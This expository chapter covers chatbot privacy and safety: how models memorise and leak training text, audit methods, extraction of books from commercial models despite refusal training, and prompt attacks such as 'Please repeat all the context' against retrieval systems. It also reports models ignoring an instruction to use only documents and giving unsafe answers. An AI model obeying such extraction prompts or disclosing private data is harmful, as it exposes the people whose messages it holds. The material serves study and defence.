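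Kim Jong-youn said that Iruda would learn only the structure of a sentence and change all of its content. If that always worked, any private fact in the sentence would disappear. His example, "I'm still doing this", contains no private fact, so it can't show whether one would be removed. The rewriting system of Weston and colleagues is a better test. It changed the writer's home state but kept the move from Austin. Facts may survive less often in Iruda 2.0, because a purely generative model doesn't work from a stored sentence. Lee reports that 99.56% of its replies in a random sample were safe, but gives no separate figure for replies that contained facts about real people.

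Pseudonymising the training data probably did more for privacy than blocking old sentences, since a model is unlikely to give out a stranger's full name and address if those details never appeared in its training text. However, it is still difficult to find every personal detail in billions of messages. In 2025 Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer told Moon, in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, that the company had built new anonymisation processes and brought in outside experts.

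A more direct safeguard would apply the threshold to facts instead of sentences. Before sending a reply, the system would list its specific details (a vet's, Mangwon-dong, the late shift, this week) and count how many people in the original messages match all of them. Each version of the animal-hospital sentence might match only one person, in which case the system would block both. It would still allow "I'm on my way". The system would have to recognise the same fact in different words, which is harder than comparing strings of letters. It would also need the original messages with their identifying details intact, so the company would have to keep the data that pseudonymisation is supposed to remove.

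## How generative models repeat training text, and how audits measure it

After Scatter Lab replaced Iruda's reply bank with a generative model, the chatbot no longer picked its replies from a list of people's messages. Those messages could still reach strangers, because a generative model sometimes memorizes a passage of its training text and repeats it.

### Why prediction leads to memorisation

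For each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the training text, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token a little more probable after the ones before it. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar or the usual answers to a greeting. But suppose one message reads "The gate code is 7294." A model using only general knowledge could predict that digits will follow "code is", but not which ones, so it would give each digit a chance of one in ten and the whole code one in 10,000. The model can predict the code better only by storing it.

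If the code appears only once in the training text, it usually changes the parameters too little for the model to reproduce it later. Repetition makes reproduction much more likely. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose whole training text is public. The long passages these models reproduced had usually occurred several times in that text, often dozens of times, but some had occurred only once. When the model Comma wrote without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens that appeared exactly once in its training text.

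A generative model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, regardless of who wrote the copies. Requiring a minimum number of writers for each reply keeps the address 14 Mill Lane out of a reply bank, but training a generative model on the 120 messages that contain the address increases the risk that the model will memorise it. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training.

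Larger models also memorise more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on passages from *The Great Gatsby*. The model with 7 billion parameters had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of continuing each of 240 passages almost exactly as in the book. The number of such passages rose to 535 for the model with 13 billion parameters and 4,324 for the one with 70 billion.

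Prompt length matters because a longer quotation from the training text leaves fewer plausible continuations. Thousands of letters begin "Thank you for", but two full opening paragraphs may match only one. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduced more training text when the prompt was longer, when the text had more duplicates and when the model was larger.

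Before large language models became dominant, researchers already knew that dialogue systems could repeat their training text. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, planted invented secrets in training conversations and showed that a dialogue model could leak them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extracted real training text, including personal details, from OpenAI's GPT-2. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did the same with ChatGPT, although its developers had trained it to behave as an assistant rather than to continue documents.

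### An audit step by step

Planted secrets are convenient because the researchers know exactly what to look for. A regurgitation audit has to find out how much a model reproduces of text that was in the training data anyway. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose passages that are known to be in the training text, typically 100 tokens long.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, the prefix.
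3. Let the model write the next 50. It can always take the most probable token, which gives one fixed continuation, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives a different continuation on each try.
4. Compare the result with the real continuation, or search the whole training text for it.
5. Rule out coincidence and copying from the prompt.

The choice in the fourth step greatly affects how much copying an audit finds. When Barmina and colleagues gave their models prefixes from training documents, only 1.0 to 2.2% of the outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document, but 9.0 to 13.6% contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training text. An audit that checked only for the expected continuation would have missed most of the copying.

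Coincidence is a serious problem for short matches. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by testing the model OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages from its training text and on passages from articles that appeared after its training data ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

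They turned this comparison into a test. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model gives to its real continuation. The auditor also scores N similar passages that the model has never seen, and then computes for the passage s

q(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If there are 999 unseen passages and none of them scores as high as s, then q(s) is 1/1,000. An auditor who counts a passage as memorised only when q(s) is this low will wrongly count about one unseen passage in 1,000. The test's reliability depends on how closely the two sets match. Comparing private chats with unseen Wikipedia articles, for example, would mainly measure the difference between chats and encyclopaedia articles.

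Chat messages are hard to audit because they are short. "I've had it since I was nine. You get used to the needles" has about 16 tokens, so an audit that counts only matches of 50 tokens or more would miss it, even if the model repeated it to every user with diabetes. A lower limit would catch it, along with many stock phrases. The comparison with unseen text can help tell copied messages from stock phrases. It could also have explained why 3% of replies from Weston and colleagues' generative model overlapped heavily with sentences from its training conversations. If the replies overlapped just as often with similar conversations outside the training data, they were probably stock phrases.

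A chat model that is given a sentence and told to repeat it will usually do so, whether or not the sentence was in its training text, so the repetition isn't evidence of memorisation. An audit of a system with retrieval has to allow for copying from the retrieved text in the same way. Less obvious cases of copying from the prompt have misled researchers. One published method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also got it to work on Llama 2 for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

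### How likely a passage is to appear

A single try shows only whether the passage appeared that time, but an auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate how likely it was to appear. For a passage y after a prefix x, this probability p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model can compute them all in one run over the passage, without generating any text. A long passage has a realistic chance of appearing only if its tokens have very high probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.87, the probability of the whole passage is about 0.001, and if each has a probability of 0.5, it is less than one in a million billion.

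Users can try more than once, and a popular chatbot has many users. If each try is independent and uses the same prefix, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the passage has a probability p = 0.001 of appearing on each try, the chance that it never appears in n = 1,000 tries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore about 63%, and about 3,000 tries raise this to 95%. An audit that samples each prefix once would almost certainly miss such a passage, but a service with millions of users could produce it regularly if many of them happened to write something like the prefix.

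The formula also shows that a model can memorise text that it will never realistically produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to passages from a newer book by the same author, which could not have been in its training data. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter version had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries. For a passage with p = 10⁻²¹, reaching a 95% chance would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 tries a second.

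Someone whose message is in the training text would care mainly about the 12.3%, since only text the model outputs can expose them to a stranger. The larger figure matters for whether the model contains a copy in the legal sense.

### Nearly the same words

The product above gives the probability of one exact sequence of tokens. If the model changes a comma, the result no longer counts as a match, although any reader would recognise the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of all the continuations v that are close enough to the original y:

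p_near = Σ p(v | x), over all v with d(v, y) ≤ 5

Here d(v, y) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns v into y. In a 50-token passage, the limit of 5 allows changes to about a tenth of the text.

For some passages from *The Great Gatsby*, the largest Llama 2 model had no chance of producing the exact text but an over 85% chance of producing nearly the same text. The sampling method considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so the model could not reproduce a passage exactly if any token in it fell outside that set, even if the rest of its output matched the book closely.

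The differences can be as small as a single space, as in one passage where "money— that" differed from "money—that". The model had a probability below 0.001 of producing the exact version, but 0.777 of producing a near-match. Anyone who gave the model that prefix twice would have about a 95% chance of getting a near-match at least once. An audit that counted only exact matches would probably have recorded nothing, even after hundreds of tries.

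Near-matching can take a lot of computation because replacing one or two of 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, gives more than a trillion possible variants. The researchers kept only the model's 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the finished ones that were close enough to the book. This total can miss some variants, so the true probability may be higher. The largest OLMo 2 model had memorised 0.61% of the Wikipedia passages tested when the measure was an exact match with its single most probable continuation, and 2.57% by the new method.

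An audit that allows five changed tokens still misses text that the model has reworded more thoroughly, and so does Scatter Lab's block on human-written sentences.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) matched text by meaning instead. They were looking for post-training examples, which developers use to turn a model that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A typical example is a short exchange with a request and a good answer, and some collections include conversations between people and chatbots. For OLMo 2, the researchers had about 939,000 such examples to compare with the model's output.

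The researchers used an embedding model, which works much like the encoders in a retrieval chatbot and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. In one case, OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice maths problem from its training data with the same question, the same answer and nearly the same working, but different wrong options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 when compared by characters, well below the usual 0.9 threshold for a near-copy. The researchers estimate that character matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they recovered.

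Matching by meaning suits post-training data because much of an example's value lies in its structure. A competitor could train on the altered maths problem as usefully as on the original. It also suits private facts, which can harm people just as much when reworded. But it makes coincidental matches more likely, since two people can easily write much the same question about percentages independently. A meaning-based audit of chat messages would therefore need a comparison with unseen messages even more than a word-for-word audit does.

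### Ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to extract its training text, and they rarely begin a conversation by quoting 50 tokens of it. An audit of deliberate extraction measures how much of that text a determined person could get from the model, while an audit of ordinary use measures how much the model repeats to people who didn't ask for it.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of how chat models repeat existing text in ordinary use. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a film review. Depending on the model, about 7 to 15% of the output consisted of stretches of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. The count excluded text that a model could have copied from the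 prompt.

Fifty characters is only about ten words, so these figures include stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Two comparisons suggest that memorisation also contributed. The overlap was almost twice as high in news articles about events the models could have read about in training as in articles about later events. Stories and explanations that people wrote on the same subjects also overlapped less with the web than the models' texts did, and more than half of the human texts contained no such stretch. Film reviews were an exception, because some people had plagiarised. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped by at least 80%, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

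Long copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a matching stretch of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained a matching stretch of 1,000 characters.

Barmina and colleagues later compared ordinary and deliberate reproduction in the same models. When the prompt was an everyday sentence that did not appear in the training text, 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs contained a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens, compared with 9.0 to 13.6% when the prompt was a prefix from the training text. With no prompt, the figure was 1.9 to 41.4%, mostly because the models wrote out software licences, computer code and other text that occurs in many places. None of these models had been trained to be chatbots, so the rates for chatbots could be higher or lower.

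The developers of Mimir, a small Danish and English chat model, used this method to audit their own model, with the advantage of knowing exactly what it was trained on. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report that they gave the model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 prefixes from training documents, then searched about 141 million documents for text matching its output. The ordinary prompts produced only two matches of 50 tokens or more, while the prefixes produced matches of that length with 847 documents.

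The developers report these matches as a percentage of all the documents they searched, which gives 0.0006% for the prefixes. This makes the result look more reassuring than it is, because 2,000 prefixes could not have elicited most of 141 million documents. The two matches from 1,000 ordinary prompts are more informative, though 1,000 is a small sample of what people might write to a chatbot.

Their second audit is stronger evidence because it covered far more passages. They gave Mimir 64 tokens at a time from its training data and checked whether the model's most probable continuation matched the next 64 exactly. It matched 5,562 times in 136.6 million tests, or about once in 25,000. Only 61 of the matches contained coherent prose, and only one contained prose that the reviewers considered expressive. The most serious copyright concern the reviewers found was a repetitive traditional children's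 song.

This audit would have missed near-matches and text that the model produces only under random sampling. Even if the true rate were several times higher, though, it would still be very low. That is encouraging for Mimir, but it doesn't mean larger chatbots are equally safe, because Mimir has 1.78 billion parameters and larger models memorise more.

### Extracting books from deployed models

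Companies train their chatbots to refuse to reproduce copyrighted books, and often add filters that block such text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these protections in four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence can't explain the results. The settings differed between models, so the four figures can't be used to rank them. In most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, they recovered 10% or less of the book.

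The high figures show that a model can hold most of a book while rarely quoting it in normal use. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report the same gap in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. In its normal form, GPT-4o reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from the 81 books they tested. Yet they recovered single passages of more than 460 words from the commercial models in their study, and up to 85 to 90% of some books. They conclude that the training that makes a chat model refuse such requests hides the memorised text but does not remove it.

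All of these models have successors. Famous novels are also close to the worst case for memorization, because the web contains many copies and quotations of them, while most private messages appear only once. But if training a chatbot to refuse can hide a whole novel, it can also hide someone's address. An operator who never sees the address in ordinary conversations can't conclude that the model no longer contains it.

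### What a failed extraction leaves open

An audit that fails to extract a passage shows only that the prompts it used, with its way of choosing tokens, did not produce the passage, and another prompt might. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that longer prefixes, or prompts that someone adapts as they go, might extract more from Mimir than their own tests did. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a study of reliability in machine learning, treats what such attacks recover as a loose lower bound on how much a model has memorised.

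A failed extraction doesn't show that a passage was absent from the training text. A model loses, or never stores, most of its training text. If a company trained it on someone's messages without permission, the model might reproduce none of them.

A more basic problem is that outsiders rarely have the training text. Aerni and colleagues searched 10 terabytes of web pages instead, so they could not detect copying from newer or private sources. Ahmed and colleagues used books that are common in known training collections, and relied on the length of the matches to show that the models must have learned from those books. Neither method works for private chats, which are not on the web and are usually too short for a match alone to prove that a model learned from them.

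Often only the developer can properly audit a chatbot like Iruda 2.0. A woman who suspects it learned from her messages could type the beginning of one and see whether the chatbot finishes it. To interpret a match, she would need to compare it with results for similar messages the model had never seen, and preferably have the token probabilities, which commercial services usually do not reveal. If the chatbot writes something else, she still won't know whether her messages were in the training text.

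## Systems that retrieve human text and rewrite it

If the woman's chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the operator might have stored her messages in the collection that the system searches before it answers, or the developer might have trained the model on them.

With retrieval, the probability of a reply y depends on the context x and also on R(q, D), the few texts in a collection D that best fit the user's latest message, q. It becomes

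p(y | x, R(q, D))

rather than p(y | x). The retriever can rank texts with the same kind of vectors as a retrieval chatbot, but the system doesn't simply send what it finds. The model may quote the retrieved text, reword it, mix it with something it memorised in training, or ignore it.

### Which source a detail came from

An operator who logs the model's input can detect when a reply copies a detail from supplied text by searching the input for that detail. If a reply contains a real phone number that is in the training text but not in the input, the model has probably memorised it, though it may have produced the number by chance.

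This check fails when the number is in both the retrieved text and the training text. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that the collections RAG systems search often overlap with training text, and that the reply alone then can't show which source the model used. An auditor has to change the input and compare the results. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes running the model with and without the retrieved text. *Cited but Unused* (2026) builds on another method, entity substitution, which replaces a name in the retrieved text. For example, if a document says that a clinic is on Mill Lane, the auditor could change this to Park Road. The model used the document if it now answers "Park Road", and relied on memory if it still answers "Mill Lane".

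A citation can't replace these tests. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes whether a document supports an answer from whether the answer came from it. Asking the model may not help either, because it might only judge whether the answer fits what it learned in training.

### From one borrowed line to a stack of documents

Early dialogue systems of this kind retrieved a single line of conversation. Weston and colleagues' system at first made little use of that line, and only 8% of its replies shared more than 80% of their words with it. The researchers then removed the description of the chatbot's character from the generative model's input, but not from the retriever's, so that the model had to rely more on the retrieved line. The share of replies with that much overlap rose to 42%.

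They added their rule for restoring the stored sentence because small changes usually made a sentence worse. For example, in a line about someone who broke their nose trying to "peak in on a jazz concert", the model replaced "peak" with "glacier". The rule raised the share to 53%. People rated the systems that copied more as more engaging. The average rating rose from 2.94 out of 5 for the basic version to 3.50 and then 3.80, slightly above the 3.66 for retrieval alone. The chatbot also took personal details from the retrieved sentences and told one user that it owned a Nissan Sentra.

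By 2023, developers could give a general-purpose model several retrieved replies and tell it to use them. Raposo, Coheur and Martins (2023), in *Prompting, Retrieval, Training*, built a customer-service system that searched past conversations for five possible answers. They prompted the model to be empathic, informative and useful, and to base its reply on those answers. For the largest version of FLAN-T5, an open model, a measure of word overlap with the reply a person had actually given rose from 0.14 to 0.21. Training a smaller model on the conversations worked better, scoring 0.28, and adding retrieval raised that score only to 0.30. They recommend retrieval mainly where new conversations differ from the training data, as might happen at a company with few conversations of its own.

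In a real service, this design would put staff replies to five other customers into the model's input. If one of those replies confirmed a delivery to 14 Mill Lane, the model would have to identify the address as another customer's and leave it out.

An early test suggested that models would often keep such details. In *Are Chatbots Ready for Privacy-Sensitive Applications?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to summarise cover letters from 100 invented job applicants. They reported that it kept personal details word for word in 57.4% of cases, but this figure is an average of six scores, not all of which measure exact copying. ChatGPT kept 84.8% of full names, but the scores for addresses and social security numbers measure similarity to the original, so a half-masked number still counts in part. The average fell to 30.5% when they told ChatGPT to comply with European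 data protection law, and to 15.2% when they also listed what to remove.

The tested model is long out of date. And keeping a name in a summary of job applications isn't necessarily a leak, because the recruiter already has the letters and needs to know who wrote them. It would be a leak if the summary reached another applicant.

### Retrieval can replace one leak with another

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both sources of leakage. To extract the retrieved text, they wrote prompts that named a topic, which determined what the retriever found, and added a command such as "Please repeat all the context". Using 250 prompts about particular diseases, they extracted 148 relevant passages from a system that combined GPT-3.5 Turbo with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients.

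Having a model first summarise the retrieved text roughly halved the leakage when the attacker was collecting whatever came up. It did little against an attacker who asked for something specific, probably because a good summary keeps what is relevant to the request.

For memorised text, they used GPT-Neo, a small model whose training data included staff emails from Enron, an American energy company. The emails became public after the company collapsed. They gave the model 5,000 prompts such as "Please email me at" and counted the real contact details in its output. The table shows how the counts changed when they added different kinds of text to the input.

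| Text added to the input | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Email addresses from retrieved text | Phone numbers from retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | – | – |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | – | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 20 | 65 |

When the model retrieved text from Wikipedia, it almost stopped giving out addresses it had memorised. Retrieving from other people's emails also suppressed the memorised addresses, but the model gave out contact details from those emails instead. An operator who adds a collection of private messages to a model may therefore protect the people in the training text while exposing the people in the collection.

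Adding only random characters removed about three-quarters of the memorised addresses, so some of the protection may come from adding any text at all. However, random characters made almost no difference when the researchers prompted the model with the first 100 tokens of a training email. The model reconstructed the continuation in 213 of 1,000 cases without added text, 211 with random characters and 70 with Wikipedia passages.

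### Leakage over ten turns

Each of these attacks consisted of one message and one reply, but most chatbot users write several messages. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested whether retrieval still protects training data over a whole conversation. It reports that none of the 72 studies covered by *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in RAG, had measured this.

Their test, CRELT, used three open models (GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B), all trained on a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. The researchers extracted 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from those emails. At each turn the system retrieved two passages from Wikipedia, and the researchers checked that the Wikipedia collection contained none of these contact details.

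Each conversation had ten turns. The attacker began with the first twelve words of a real Enron email. These words came from the email's header and usually included a few addresses. The other nine messages were fixed phrases such as "Please call me at" and "My office number at Enron is". The researchers ran 600 conversations for each combination of model and settings.

Because the opening message contained real addresses, they needed a rule to separate memorised details from copied ones. Let Oₜ be the real contact details in the reply at turn t, and Iₜ those in the model's input at that turn, including the retrieved passages and any earlier messages the model can still see. A detail g counts as a leak at turn t only if

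g ∈ Oₜ, g ∉ O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₜ₋₁ and g ∉ Iₜ

The researchers count a leak only when the model produces an exact address or number that isn't in the input and that it hasn't already given in that conversation. Suppose the attacker's first message contains Ann's address and the model repeats it, then gives Bob's address in its second reply and again in its fifth. This counts as one leak, because the model could have copied Ann's address and had already revealed Bob's by the fifth reply. Without this rule, the researchers would have counted far too many leaks, since 29 to 53% of the matches in their main experiment were already in the input.

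The next table gives the average number of leaks per conversation. "History kept" means the model received all earlier turns, and "history cleared" means it received only the latest message.

| Model | History cleared, no retrieval | History cleared, retrieval | History kept, no retrieval | History kept, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
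| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leakage by 74 to 83% when the history was cleared, but by only 26 to 38% when the model could see it. With retrieval on, keeping the history multiplied the leaks by between 3.6 and 4.9. (Without retrieval, Pythia-12B seems to leak less when it keeps the history. This is largely an effect of the rule, because the addresses in the opening message stay in the input and so never count.)

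With retrieval on, models that saw only the previous turn leaked at least as much on average as models that saw the whole conversation. That turn usually contained the model's own latest reply, which often looked like part of an email, and this was presumably enough to make the model continue in the same way. An operator could clear the history completely, but then the chatbot couldn't answer questions that depend on earlier turns, such as "What about the other one?"

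To test whether the content of the retrieved passages mattered, the researchers replaced them with random Wikipedia passages of the same length. With the history cleared, the random passages achieved 91 to 99.5% of the reduction, so nearly all of retrieval's benefit came from the extra text in the input. With the history kept, they achieved 47 to 78%, but these results varied too much to show whether relevant passages did any better. Either way, treating retrieval as a privacy safeguard would be unwise, particularly since real collections may themselves contain private information.

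Some of the leaks may have been guesses. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that sees a name can construct a real address without memorising it. When the researchers excluded every address the model could have built from words in its input or reply, keeping the history still produced at least 3.6 times as many leaks. An attacker would struggle to use the results, because only 18 to 28% of the new email addresses the models produced were real ones from the Enron data.

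The study's implications for current chatbots are less clear. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023, and the researchers used versions trained only to continue text, not to converse or refuse requests. They had little choice, because the method requires a model whose training text is known. Current chat models would probably refuse many of these requests, but the experiments with novels showed that such training can hide memorised text without removing it. The study's leak rates may therefore be a poor guide to those of a current chatbot. The finding about history is a better reason for concern, because an audit that sends one message at a time would miss the effect.

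### Harmless documents and harmful answers

Retrieving text from a reliable source can make a chatbot's answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. Eight of the models were markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

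Harmful paragraphs explained only a small part of this, since the researchers' checks flagged 5.3% of the retrieved sets. When the retrieved paragraphs were all judged safe, 7.9% of Llama-3-8B's answers were still unsafe. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it used a text about police tracking cars by GPS to advise someone on evading the police. At other times it added dangerous information from its own training, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that requests to summarise documents differ too much from the requests that developers train models to refuse.

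Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by choosing which documents the models received. For each harmful question, they gave five small open models a Wikipedia article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, unrelated articles, or nothing. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when given the article containing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with that article.

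The on-topic articles that lacked the answer had much less effect. Three models were about as safe with them as without any documents, or safer, and a fourth was slightly less safe. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B. It refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but with on-topic articles it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then listed steps anyway. Unrelated articles made every model safer, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't cover the question.

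These results weaken the claim that harmless documents generally make models unsafe. An and colleagues called a document unsafe only if two models flagged it, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have contained useful parts of an answer in neutral, encyclopaedic prose. But both studies found that a model's refusals without documents do not reliably predict how it behaves with them, so an operator who adds retrieval needs to test the combined system.

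### A joke without its author

Retrieved text can also be harmless where it was written but become bad advice when a system repeats it as an answer. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, told someone whose cheese was sliding off their pizza to mix "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into the sauce. According to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users*, the idea came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called Fucksmith. The Daily Dot notes that the comment was too old to have been an attempt to trick an AI system.

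On Reddit, the username alone was a hint not to follow the recipe, and readers could see the rest of the discussion. The AI answer kept the quantity and the reasoning but removed the name and the joking tone, presenting a stranger's joke as a cooking tip from Google. Even a retrieval chatbot that sent the comment unchanged might have preserved some of the humour.

The system had not invented anything. *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about this and similar mistakes, explains that the feature shows only information that top web results support. That safeguard doesn't help if the supporting page is a joke. For the question "How many rocks should I eat?", the system also found a satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its website.

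Models have difficulty using tone even when it is still in the text. *Reading with Intent* (2025) tested question-answering systems on sarcastic passages. Rewriting the passages in a neutral tone helped the models when the facts were correct, but made almost no difference when the sarcastic passages contained false information. This would be expected, because a neutral rewrite keeps the false statement but removes the clue that its author didn't mean it. An earlier paper on the same task, *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024), found that warning the model about sarcasm improved its results by only 1.8%.

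Google responded by limiting satire and humour in the summaries, and by using less material from ordinary users where it could mislead. But in June, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Google was recommending the glue again, this time citing a news article about the original mistake. Citing a news organisation made the advice look more reliable, although the article had reported it as an error.

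Google has since restored some of the missing information about authors. Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI answers would include previews of online discussions, with details such as the writer's name or handle, or the community where they posted. A user who saw "Fucksmith" next to the glue recipe would be more likely to get the joke. But the heading above the forum quotes in Google's own example was "Expert Advice", according to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*. Google told Engadget that the heading varies.

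## Filtering candidate replies before one is sent

The operator of a retrieval chatbot can filter replies at two points. A bank filter deletes sentences from the reply bank before any conversation begins. A conversation-time filter checks each candidate together with the context just before the chatbot replies. Google had the same two opportunities to stop the glue recipe. It could have kept the joke out of the material its summaries draw on, or checked the finished answer against the question before showing it.

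### Cleaning the bank

Developers first decide what counts as harmful, such as threats, insults or sexual remarks. A program then scores each sentence in the bank individually, using a list of offensive words, a safety classifier or both. The developers delete sentences that score above a chosen limit, and people may read the borderline cases. Sentences added later have to pass the same check.

Because the bank of replies is finite, filtering can cover every reply the chatbot could send. Once a sentence is deleted, no message from a user can make the chatbot send it, because the chatbot selects only from what remains. There is no such guarantee with a generative model. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a model's possible replies are too numerous, and depend too much on context,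 for anyone to explore them all before release.

The guarantee covers only one exact string of words, though. In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues studied 6.25 million pairs of messages from SimSimi, a commercial chat service. They warn that users can defeat automatic filters by deliberately misspelling offensive words. Deleting one spelling leaves the others in the bank. If the bank grows from users' chats, as Cleverbot's did, a deleted sentence can also return when somebody types it again.

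### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a bank holds 100 million sentences, about as many as Iruda's, and 0.1% of them are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful sentences and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful sentences | Good sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Deleted | 99,000 | 999,000 |
| Left in the bank | 1,000 | 98,901,000 |

The filter leaves 1,000 harmful sentences in the bank and wrongly deletes about a million good ones. Only 9% of the deleted sentences are harmful, because the bank contains far more good sentences than harmful ones. People could restore most of the good ones by reading everything the filter flagged, which would take one person about nine months at five seconds a sentence.

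The 1,000 survivors are much harder to find because they make up about one in 99,000 of the remaining sentences. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing even one, so a developer who finds nothing wrong in such a sample still doesn't know whether any remain in the bank.

Early filters caught far less than 99% of unsafe lines in difficult tests. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, tested three tools on 500 lines from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A list of offensive words caught 6.9% of the unsafe lines, a free service called Perspective API caught 34.6%, and a safety classifier for dialogue caught 49.3%. A filter that caught 49.3% would leave about 51,000 harmful sentences in the example bank. An ordinary bank would probably be easier to filter, because provoked conversations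 tend to contain subtler offences.

The same classifier flagged "I'm not much of a wine drinker. I'm more of a whiskey guy." Such mistakes can affect some groups more than others. Bergman and colleagues note that classifiers can learn to associate toxicity with words for people's identities, or with African American English. A filter with this fault might delete "I came out as gay last year" from the bank of replies, leaving the chatbot with fewer good replies for a gay user.

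How many users see a harmful sentence depends on how often the chatbot selects the survivors. Let π(r) be the share of all its replies that consist of the sentence r, and M the number of replies it sends in a day. The expected number of harmful replies a day is

M × Σ π(r), where the sum runs over the harmful sentences left in the bank.

Suppose M is 10 million. If the chatbot selected every sentence equally often, the 1,000 survivors would reach users about 100 times a day. But if one survivor were the best match for one in every 1,000 messages, that sentence alone would go out 10,000 times a day. If all the survivors answered questions that nobody asks, no user would see them.

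Like private sentences, harmful replies that pass the filter may well make up a larger share of the replies chosen than of the bank. This is because the ranking favors replies like those people give, and people often answer an insult with another. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5 to 30% of what users write to chatbots is abusive.

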